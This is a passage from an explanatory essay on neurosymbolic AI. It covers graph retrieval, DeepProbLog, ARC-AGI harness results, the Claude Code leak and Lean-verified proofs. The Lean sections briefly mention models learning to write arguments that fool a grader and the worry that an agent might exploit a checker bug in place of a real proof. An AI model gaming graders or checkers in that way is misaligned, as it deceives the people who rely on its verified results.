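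The comparison used the same model and data, but the graph came with an ontology that described the business in meaningful terms, such as policies and claims. The description of the tables lacked this information. So the experiment is good evidence that writing down what the data mean helps a model, but much weaker evidence that the graph format helps. Meloni and colleagues, whom Jakovác and Telcs cite, similarly found that models got substantially better at turning scientific questions into graph queries when they received explicit information about the entities and relations involved.

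In a 2024 follow-up, Allemang and Sequeda had software check each query against the ontology and return any violations for the model to repair. Accuracy rose to 72%, and the system declined to answer another 8% of questions. The check could catch a query for a building's policy number, but not a well-formed query that answered a different question from the one posed. A current model may recover much more of the meaning from the tables alone.

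Graph retrieval applies a similar idea to documents. Ordinary retrieval finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector and puts them in the prompt. In graph retrieval, a language model first extracts entities and the links between them from all the documents. Suppose one document says Ana has joined a firm, and another says the firm has moved to Porto. Ordinary retrieval may miss the second document when asked for Ana's city, because it does not mention her, but a graph connects the two documents through the firm.

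Results for graph retrieval are mixed. Han and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, found that ordinary retrieval did better on questions about a single fact, and graph retrieval did better on questions that combined several. The graphs extracted from the documents also contained only about two-thirds of the answers, and searching a graph could not recover what the extracting model had left out. Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, noted that graph retrieval often does worse than ordinary retrieval on real-world tasks, and set out to identify the tasks where it helps.

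Some of the larger gains in earlier studies may come from poor tests. Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, pointed out that many test questions had little to do with the documents, and that the language models acting as judges were biased, for example by the order of the answers. When they corrected both problems, the gains of three graph methods were much smaller than previously reported.

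A stronger model can also connect the two documents by reading that Ana has joined the firm, then running a second search for the firm. Repeated searches take longer, but nobody has to build a graph or keep it up to date. The graph is more likely to be worth the effort when many people ask questions that need the same connections, or when an answer has to cover every matching entry, such as a list of everyone who has 24 June off.

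### Learning to read digits from their sum

Rules can also help to train a network. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines a neural network with a logic program whose statements have probabilities. In its best-known test, the network is trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum, so it has to learn to recognize single digits without labels for them.

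Imagine that the only digits are 0 and 1. The network reads the first image as 0 with probability 0.8 and as 1 with probability 0.2. It reads the second as 0 with probability 0.3 and as 1 with probability 0.7. The logic program contains the rule for addition, and it lists the ways to get a sum of 1:

```
First is 0, second is 1:   0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
First is 1, second is 0:   0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
The sum is 1:              0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62
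```

If the correct sum is 1, the program should have given it a probability close to 1, so 0.62 is too low. The calculation also shows how to correct the network. Of the 0.62, 0.56 (about 90%) came from the case of a 0 followed by a 1. So, given that the sum is 1, the first image is a 0 with probability 0.90, and the second is a 1 with the same probability.

Training moves the network's readings towards those values. A small step might move the first image's reading from 0.8 to 0.82 and the second's from 0.7 to 0.74, which raises the probability of the correct sum to about 0.65. The second reading moves further because it started further from its target. If the label had been 2, both images would have had to be 1s, and training would have pushed the first reading strongly away from 0.

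This works because the program only adds and multiplies probabilities, so the training software can calculate how a small change in each reading would affect the result. Training doesn't change the rule. Afterward, an engineer could replace addition with multiplication in the rule and keep the same digit reader.

The method needs much more computation when many readings interact. If each image could show any of the ten digits, two images allow 100 combinations and six allow a million. A program can often group these combinations, as it can for sums, but in general the exact calculation has the same computational limits as other forms of reasoning with incomplete knowledge.

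Current models can already read handwritten digits, so they would gain nothing from this approach. It makes more sense for data that no existing model can interpret, such as signals from a new instrument, when people know how the parts determine the result but have not labelled the parts.

### Swapping 0 and 1

Suppose that the label gives only whether the two digits differ, instead of their sum. Now consider a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

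| True digits | Network's reading | Do the true digits differ? | Do the readings differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | no |

The network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 but still gets every answer right, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. More training data of the same kind would not correct the misreading, because the network's answers would already match the labels. Labeling each pair of digits with its sum would correct it, since the network would read 0 + 0 as 1 + 1 and answer 2. But if every training pair added up to 1, the network could still swap the digits and get every sum right.

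*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) gives an example with higher stakes. A self-driving car has a rule that it must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two will still stop whenever it should. If somebody reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that permits driving through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may mistake a pedestrian for a red light and fail to stop.

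Shortcuts weaken one of the main arguments for hybrids, that people can inspect their rules. Anyone who inspects the ambulance's rules will find them correct, but the symbol for "red light" does not stand for red lights. The remedy is to check the network's readings as well as the final answers. In the example with two digits, one labelled picture of a 0 would rule out a consistent swap. A network that has already learned from many labelled pictures is also less likely to start with the wrong reading. Stronger models should therefore reduce the problem, although the rules alone do not steer them away from it.

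### An extra point in a triangle

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, solves olympiad geometry problems by using a language model to guide a symbolic search. The search program, called a deduction engine, applies fixed rules of geometry to the known facts about a diagram until it proves the required result or runs out of new conclusions. If it runs out, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again.

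A simple example is proving that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. Suppose the engine's rules yield nothing useful from the triangle alone. The model adds a point D in the middle of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their corresponding angles are equal, including those at B and C. The engine can easily check whether D helps, but without the model it would have infinitely many points to try.

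The developers trained the language model without any human proofs. They generated random diagrams, had the symbolic engine derive what followed, and traced each conclusion back to the parts of the diagram it needed. When a proof used a point that was not in the problem statement, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million proofs. The symbolic engine therefore generated the language model's training data and also checked its suggestions.

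On a set of 30 olympiad problems, AlphaGeometry solved 25. Its deduction engine solved 14 without the learned model, and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. Later in 2024, Sinha and colleagues solved 21 with a better symbolic baseline. They combined deduction with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, and ran the program on a laptop for up to five minutes per problem. The learned model therefore added less than the original comparison suggested.

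A bad suggestion from the model wastes time but cannot make a false proof look valid, because the engine checks every step. This makes guided search much safer than translation. But the engine proves only the problem as it is entered, and people translated the 30 problems into its notation by hand.

The general language models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary English, including one for a geometry problem. At that level, a strong model no longer needs a separate geometry engine to find a proof, though the engine can still check one.

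### AlexNot and the ARC puzzles

Case and Danger's program AlexNot shows how far symbolic search can get without a learned model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the program, which they built for ARC-AGI, a series of tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules down in advance.

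AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It scores programs by how well they compress the examples. A program that listed every coloured square would reproduce the grids but save no space, whereas "reflect the grid" is short and also applies to new grids. The search is evolutionary, creating new variants of promising programs. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on common ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search.

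The program solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each, at a cost of $0.000035. The third-best entry in the 2025 contest scored a similar 12.64%, but on a private set, according to ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the tests. NVARC, a neural system that won the contest with 24.03%, scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when Case and Danger combined it with AlexNot. Those two scores may come from different puzzles, so the 7.5-point difference may not be entirely due to the combination.

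Learned systems have since moved far ahead. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* give results for two models released in July 2026. Faisal (2026) reports the contest results of 4 December in *ARC Prize 2026*, and they include four entries above 85%. The puzzles come from different sets, so small differences between the scores mean little.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 (%) | Puzzles |
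|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33 | Public |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53 | Contest leaderboard |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4 | Semi-private |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | Semi-private |
| Fields Model, the 2026 contest winner | 91.25 | Private |

DeepSeek's model costs $0.04 per puzzle, over a thousand times as much as AlexNot, but solves four to five times as many. AlexNot is impressively cheap, and every program it finds is readable. But in an ensemble, the better the other model is, the less AlexNot can add. If the other model already scores 90%, AlexNot could add at most 10 points, and probably much less, because the remaining puzzles are likely to be hard for it too. Case and Danger themselves do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

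Explicit programs still appear among the top-ranked entries, though. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents, all running on an open language model, write and test programs for the hidden rule, and another agent inspects and revises their solutions. These agents use a learned model to do what AlexNot does with hand-written detectors and evolution. Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

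The rule can be written in English instead of a formal language. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes replacing Python programs with English instructions. Grok-4, a language model, wrote 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. If none worked perfectly, it revised each of the best five, then drew on the five best again to write five new sets. Switching to English took Berman back to the top of the leaderboard, probably because some rules are easy to describe but awkward to program. The English instructions were still explicit knowledge that the system could test and revise, but a model had to carry them out, and it could make errors that an interpreter would not.

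### Programs that stand in for a game

A program can also serve as a model of the world, in which a system tries out actions before taking them. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had a language model read the rules of a game and some recorded moves, then write Python code that lists the legal moves and works out the next position. Other software ran the code on the recorded moves and returned any errors for the model to fix. A search program then used the finished code to look ahead and choose a move, much as AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go.

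In nine of ten games, this system did as well as or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. Four of the games were new, so the model could not have seen them in training. The system could catch translation errors by checking its code against recorded moves, which was not possible with the logic problems. If the code predicts that a piece lands on one square and the record shows it on another, the code is wrong. An error in a rule that never came into play in the recorded games could still go unnoticed.

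In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the ARC tests, an agent plays a game without being given the rules. It sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover how the game works and how to win. The score compares the number of actions it uses with a human baseline. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised this to 95.35% by changing only the harness, the ordinary software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and control loop.

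Their harness has the model write a runnable program that describes which objects the grid contains and how each action changes them. It checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan before acting in the game. The comparison slightly favors the harness, because Zeng and colleagues gave games that scored below 80 a second run at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. But a second run is very unlikely to explain a rise of more than 80 points.

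Within two months, a stronger model was building such descriptions itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra built compact symbolic models of unfamiliar games. It expressed the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its actions. In one game, its notes recorded the direction of a central hub and the lengths of the moving parts. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects.

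Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily" vindicating after years of campaigning for symbolic world models. It supports the view that such models are useful. It also supports Browning and LeCun's reply that networks can learn to manipulate symbols, since nobody wrote these rules or the shorthand for Astra. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, where a system cannot check its model as easily as in a game.

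The software around a model, called the harness, still affects scores even as models improve. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one that preserves reasoning, according to Faisal, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. But ARC Prize describes the preserved reasoning as opaque, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from rules Astra wrote out and how much from information in some other form.

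## Do coding agents and written notes count as explicit structure?

The harnesses that raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 are ordinary computer programs, and so are those that let a language model work on a company's software. A coding agent, which combines a model with such a harness, reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes. Supporters of hybrid AI cite its success as evidence for their view because of the program around the model, while supporters of deep learning cite it because of the model itself. Coding agents also keep notes, but in plain English rather than the logic of the advice taker.

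### The leak of Claude Code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, by including a debugging file in a routine update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the code vindicated hybrid AI. He described a 3,167-line "kernel", print.ts, as largely a big if–then conditional with 486 branch points, inside a deterministic loop that McCarthy and Minsky would have recognised. He added that a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work, and concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

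*The Snake That Ate Itself*, the Tech Trenches article that Marcus linked to, describes the 3,167 lines as a single function in print.ts. The function runs the agent and also handles rate limits, logins, plugins and interruptions. The article presents it as an example of bad engineering.

According to 0xlumos's *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, the central loop is in a different file, query.ts. The program sends the model the conversation and a list of tools. The model replies with text, requests to use tools, or both. The program checks each request against its permission rules, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. It repeats this until the model stops requesting tools, the program reaches a limit or the user stops it. So the model chooses which files to read and what code to write, and it usually decides when the job is finished.

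### Is all software symbolic AI?

In the 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus described the symbolic tradition so broadly that all the world's software relies on it. In May 2026, he credited Claude Code on X with "500,000 lines of symbolic code". That is roughly the whole program, including its terminal display and a hidden virtual pet feature.

A reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that, by this standard, checking passwords at the ChatGPT login page would also be neurosymbolic. In a Hacker News thread about the 2025 essay, the user anuramat similarly argued that people who use Python do not become symbolic systems, because Python is not part of the thing that learns.

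The password objection seems right. Claude Code does manipulate symbols, but if every program counts as symbolic, the label cannot explain why one agent works better than another. The leaked code also contains little of the kind of knowledge that the dispute about symbols was originally about. MYCIN's rules were about infections, whereas most of the branches in print.ts deal with running Claude Code itself. Deleting the branch for rate limits, for example, would not remove any knowledge of the user's software.

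The objection about Python is weaker, because a person who works out a sum in Python still relies on a symbolic procedure for the answer, whether or not we count Python as part of the person.

Another user in the thread, YuriNiyazov, accused Marcus of first claiming that language models are the wrong approach and then retreating to the much weaker claim that they benefit from a code interpreter. Marcus replied that he had always said deep learning would need supplementing, and his earlier writing supports this. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many.

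He also made a stronger claim in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and later told Communications of the ACM that companies doing big training runs were not getting the results they expected. But models have improved enormously since then, including the ones inside Claude Code. He doesn't think the agent is sufficient, either. In a 2026 interview, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he listed better world models and reasoning about time and space among the breakthroughs still needed.

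### Same model, different harness

If Claude Code owes its success to half a million lines of symbolic code, the same model should do much worse in a simpler harness. The core of mini-SWE-agent, one such harness, is about 100 lines of Python, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026). The harness gives the model one tool, a command line, and does not shorten long conversations.

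Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in the harnesses Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real problems in open-source Python projects. On the larger of two task sets, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent.

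Liu and Han also found that, on the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same harness unchanged altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as switching harnesses. Many published comparisons rely on single runs, so some of the differences they report may be due to chance.

This is strong evidence against Marcus's explanation, at least for this kind of task. Because mini-SWE-agent also lets the model run code, the comparison is not evidence against doing so. It suggests that a model needs very little surrounding software to benefit from an interpreter. Much of the rest of a commercial harness serves other purposes, which Barbaste and colleagues list as safety, error recovery, cost and extensions. Cost can vary far more than the success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a 40-fold gap in the amount of text processed per solved task, but differences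 of only 0 to 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified to estimate how much of the difference between agents comes from the model and how much from the harness. Most models appeared in only one harness, which made the two effects hard to separate, so Bulut also analysed the 35 runs in which each model was paired with several harnesses and each harness with several models. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

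*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, provides contrary evidence. Changing the harness around one model raised its score by 11.0 points, about twice the gain from either of two model switches.

| Comparison | Changing the harness | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified | 14% of variation | 81% of variation |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8% of variation | 88% of variation |
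| Agents' Last Exam, cited by Liu and Han | 4.9 points across five harnesses | 16.8 points across twelve models |
| *DeltaScience* | 11.0 points in one switch | 5.1 and 6.0 points in two switches |

These shares depend on which systems the researchers compare. The SWE-bench runs date from 2023 to 2026, when models changed a great deal, so differences between models were bound to matter. One of the switches in *DeltaScience* was only between a model and its "Flash" version. A company choosing between two similar models may well gain more from a better harness than from the better model, even though models explain most of the progress since 2023.

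A harness can also make a large difference when it removes a particular obstacle. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens, or pieces of text, at a time. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded when the model got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The harness that had a model write and test a program for each ARC-AGI-3 game made an even larger difference.

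Other comparisons do find consistent winners. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), Hermes Agent had the highest average score of seven harnesses with all three models. But the adapter that connects a harness to the benchmark can matter as much as the harness itself. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that each of five harnesses solved some problems that no other harness solved with any of four models. But these problems changed each time Liu and Han repeated their runs, so the result may not mean that the harnesses have different strengths.

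### Notes that outlast the model

Knowledge about a user's project is mostly in other files. Developers write instructions for Claude Code in a text file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent consults for each request. According to *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025), these files cover topics such as coding style, folder layout and the commands for building and testing the software. *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (2026) reports that Santos and colleagues examined 328 of these files and found that 72.6% described the software's architecture.

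Claude Code also keeps its own memory in text files. *Inside Claude Code* describes an index that the agent always loads, topic notes that it opens when needed, and searchable records of past sessions. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task. Agents have begun to write some of these skills themselves.

A note that reads "The tests fail unless the database is running" is explicit knowledge, although it is not formal, because it is separate from the model, a developer can read and correct it, and a different company's model can use it next year. Gao and colleagues add that a record should make sense to others besides the model that wrote it, so a note in a private code would not qualify, even in a text file. They also distinguish knowledge from a log of what an agent did. A transcript of forty failed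 tests is only a record of experience until somebody works out that the database was off.

Notes like this have most of the six properties that Gao and colleagues claim for explicit knowledge, but nothing forces the model to follow them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore treats an instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a control. Compare these two ways to protect a user's files:

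```
In CLAUDE.md:            Never delete a folder and its contents.
In the permission rules: deny Bash(rm -rf *)
```

The program applies the second rule itself and blocks any command that matches the pattern. But the pattern covers only one way to delete a folder, and a short Python script could delete it without matching the pattern. The English sentence covers every method, including ones nobody thought of, but it works only if the model obeys it, so a careful developer would use both.

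### Text, graphs, tables and programs

Gao and colleagues used their own judgement, not measurements, to rate how well different forms of explicit knowledge suit different uses. The last column is a rough guide to coverage, because a form without fixed categories can hold facts its designers did not expect.

| Form | Precise queries | Counting and comparing | Tolerance of noise | Freedom from fixed categories |
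|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | low | low | high | high |
| Knowledge graph with fixed relations | high | medium | low | low |
| Knowledge graph with open relations | medium | low | medium | high |
| Tables and databases | high | high | low | low |
| Programs | not applicable | not applicable | low | medium |

Suppose a note reads, "Ana is mostly in Porto now, but keeps her Lisbon desk until March." A table with one column for the city has to drop part of this. A graph with a fixed "works in" relation can link Ana to both cities, but loses "mostly" and "until March" unless its designers provided for them. A graph with open relations can record that she "is mostly based in" Porto, but a search for everyone who "works in" Porto may then miss her. A program is good for using Ana's city to work out her days off, but awkward for storing the city itself.

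The text keeps everything, but answering "How many people have 24 June off?" means reading and interpreting every employee's note. A good language model can do this for forty people, but for forty thousand it would be slow and expensive, and a few misreadings would make the total wrong. A database would count them almost instantly, though the count would only be as accurate as its entries.

Gao and colleagues recommend keeping each piece of knowledge in its original form and recording how the forms correspond, instead of converting everything into one form. An agent could then build a table from the notes when someone needs a count, and check the notes when an entry looks odd.

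### Fifteen ways to describe a circuit

The form of a problem can matter even when a model has no external solver. Yang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) that models often have the knowledge they need but fail to use it because of how people state the problem. They call the pattern in which a model activates and organises its knowledge a "schema", and they think a well-designed language can produce a better one.

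They write the process as L⁻¹πL, read from right to left. L translates a question into the chosen language, the model π answers in that language, and L⁻¹ translates the answer back. The designer looks for the L that brings the result closest to the correct answer. Every candidate language must express the same questions and answers, so any improvement comes from the form and not from extra information.

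To test this, Yang and colleagues generated 100 questions about logic circuits and put each into 15 notations. Here is a much smaller circuit in the notation that worked best:

```
G1 = AND(A, B)
G2 = OR(G1, C)
```

The questions were about how many of a circuit's outputs would change if one input changed. For example, if A and B are 1 and C is 0, then G1 and G2 are both 1. Changing A to 0 makes both 0.

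The open model Qwen3-32B answered all of the questions correctly in this notation and 88.75% in English. The English versions were nearly four times as long. In the worst notation, which traced signals through the circuit, the model scored 12.5%.

The choice of notation mattered a great deal, but designing a better one than English was hard, and only five of the 14 alternatives scored higher. Formality alone did not help, since a version written as a list of constraints scored 21.25%. Berman had improved results on the ARC puzzles by switching from Python to English.

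Yang and colleagues suggest that the best notation worked because it defines each gate before using it, so the model can follow the signal in order. That is plausible, but their measurements of the model's attention do not clearly support the broader account of schemas. A partial truth table scored higher than English on both attention measures, yet the model answered only 21.25% of questions correctly with it. The task was also about Boolean logic, so Boolean expressions unsurprisingly suited it. The experiment is a good reason to try several notations on a new problem, but it is weak evidence that language design is the next frontier for AI.

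### When does a system use explicit knowledge?

An agent may have a folder full of notes and still answer from its weights. A usable criterion therefore has to cover what the record does as well as what it looks like, as Smith's hypothesis did. A system uses explicit knowledge of a subject if it meets two conditions:

- A record outside the model's weights states the knowledge in a form that a person or a different model can read and revise.
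- Changing the record changes the system's conclusions or actions to match, while the weights stay the same.

To apply this to Ana's firm, we could change "Lisbon" to "Porto" in an agent's notes and ask the agent for her June holiday before and after the change. We should ask several times, because agents' answers can vary between identical runs. If the answer changes from 13 June to 24 June, the agent is using the note, and if it stays at 13 June, the agent isn't.

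Some parts of Claude Code meet the criterion and others do not. CLAUDE.md counts as explicit knowledge of a project's conventions if editing it changes the code the agent writes. The agent's permission rules also qualify, and so do the branches in print.ts, but only as knowledge of matters such as rate limits. The knowledge of Python that the model gained in training does not qualify, even when the model writes it out in an answer, unless the system keeps that text and relies on it later. The preserved reasoning that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 fails the first condition as long as nobody outside OpenAI can read it.

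## What is gained by stating things in a language a machine can check?

An ordinary program can enforce a permission rule because the rule is written in a formal language. Mathematics is the clearest test of how useful such a language is, because mathematicians can state a problem completely and every step of a proof is either valid or not. Since 2024, AI systems have proved hard theorems both in formal languages and in ordinary prose, so we can compare the two approaches.

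### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it is now the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. Here is a proof in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
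theorem even_sum (a b m n : ℕ)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces four natural numbers. The second assumes that a is twice m and b is twice n. The third is the claim that a + b is twice another number. The last line is the proof. It replaces a with 2 × m and b with 2 × n, then uses a library rule to expand 2 × (m + n) into 2 × m + 2 × n, which makes both sides of the equation identical.

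Lean expands these short instructions into a complete proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every step. The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so it checks a proof much as other languages check that a program never adds a number to a name. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. If we changed the claim to a + b = 2 × (m × n), no instructions could produce a proof that passes the check, because m = n = 1 gives 4 on the left and 2 on the right.

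Proofs can also cite earlier results from Mathlib, a shared library that contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives this library as the main reason for choosing Lean.

### From a silver medal to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a successor to the geometry program that adds points to diagrams, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some of the proofs took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

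A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with 35 points. They worked entirely in English and within the contestants' time limit.

By 2026, translating a finished proof into Lean had become much easier. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, had taken about 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports. Hales puts that project at 13 million lines, which the model wrote in 11 days. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they had the proof in Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions a week later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

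On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simplified problem and found a setting where they might work for the real one. Claude then did much of the rest, and Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced" him near the end.

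The proof is derived from Stepanov's method, which settles a similar question about curves. That method uses polynomials with a zero repeated many times at the same point, just as (x − 1)³ has a triple zero at x = 1. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated zeros. Claude suggested imitating them with a chain of theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over primes of length X, the chain has about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

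### How people checked 17 million lines

The published proof consists only of Lean code. It has about 17 million lines, without a single comment, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, points out. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They used four checks that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed the week before:

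1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not another with the same name. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used only Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's code.
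4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The third check matters because any of the library's 175,187 files could redefine a term. If one of them redefined the zeta function as something simpler, the last line would look the same, but the proof would establish a different result.

The fourth check guards against mistakes in the kernel. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such mistakes, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless asked to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as most of mathematics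 does. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, while a checker written in Rust took about 28 minutes on 80.

### Discovery, training and certainty

Finding hard proofs no longer requires a formal language. AlphaProof wrote every attempt in Lean, but the models that beat its score a year later wrote in English. The local smoothing proof existed before its Lean version. Alpöge describes the main ideas of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical terms, so Lean probably did not supply them. Lean may still have helped with the rest of the proof, because an AI system that builds on its own earlier results needs a way to check them.

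For training, formal language has a clearer advantage. Google DeepMind had a language model turn about a million problems into tens of millions of statements in Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. A mistranslated problem was still useful practice, because Lean could check a proof of the statement even if it didn't match the original problem. Prose proofs need a grader, and a model may learn to write arguments that convince the grader without being correct. Developers have published few details about how they trained the gold-medal models, so outsiders can't tell how much formal proof contributed.

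The largest benefit is certainty. Alpöge's prose draft ran past 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. If only one page in ten thousand had a mistake, the draft would contain about 25, any of which might ruin the argument. Much shorter prose proofs are also hard to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note saying that several people had found problems in the proof with the help of AI models.

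Formal checking also makes it safer to rely on a model's unexpected results. Someone asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it accidentally found a smaller result about the zeta function, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Claude initially expressed doubt about the result. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the argument while Claude and another employee translated it into Lean.

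### The wrong theorem, correctly proved

A checker guarantees that the proof fits the formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the one they intended. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that a cube cannot be the sum of two other cubes, and likewise for higher powers. A careless version in Lean might read:

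```
For all natural numbers a, b, c and n:
if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ
```

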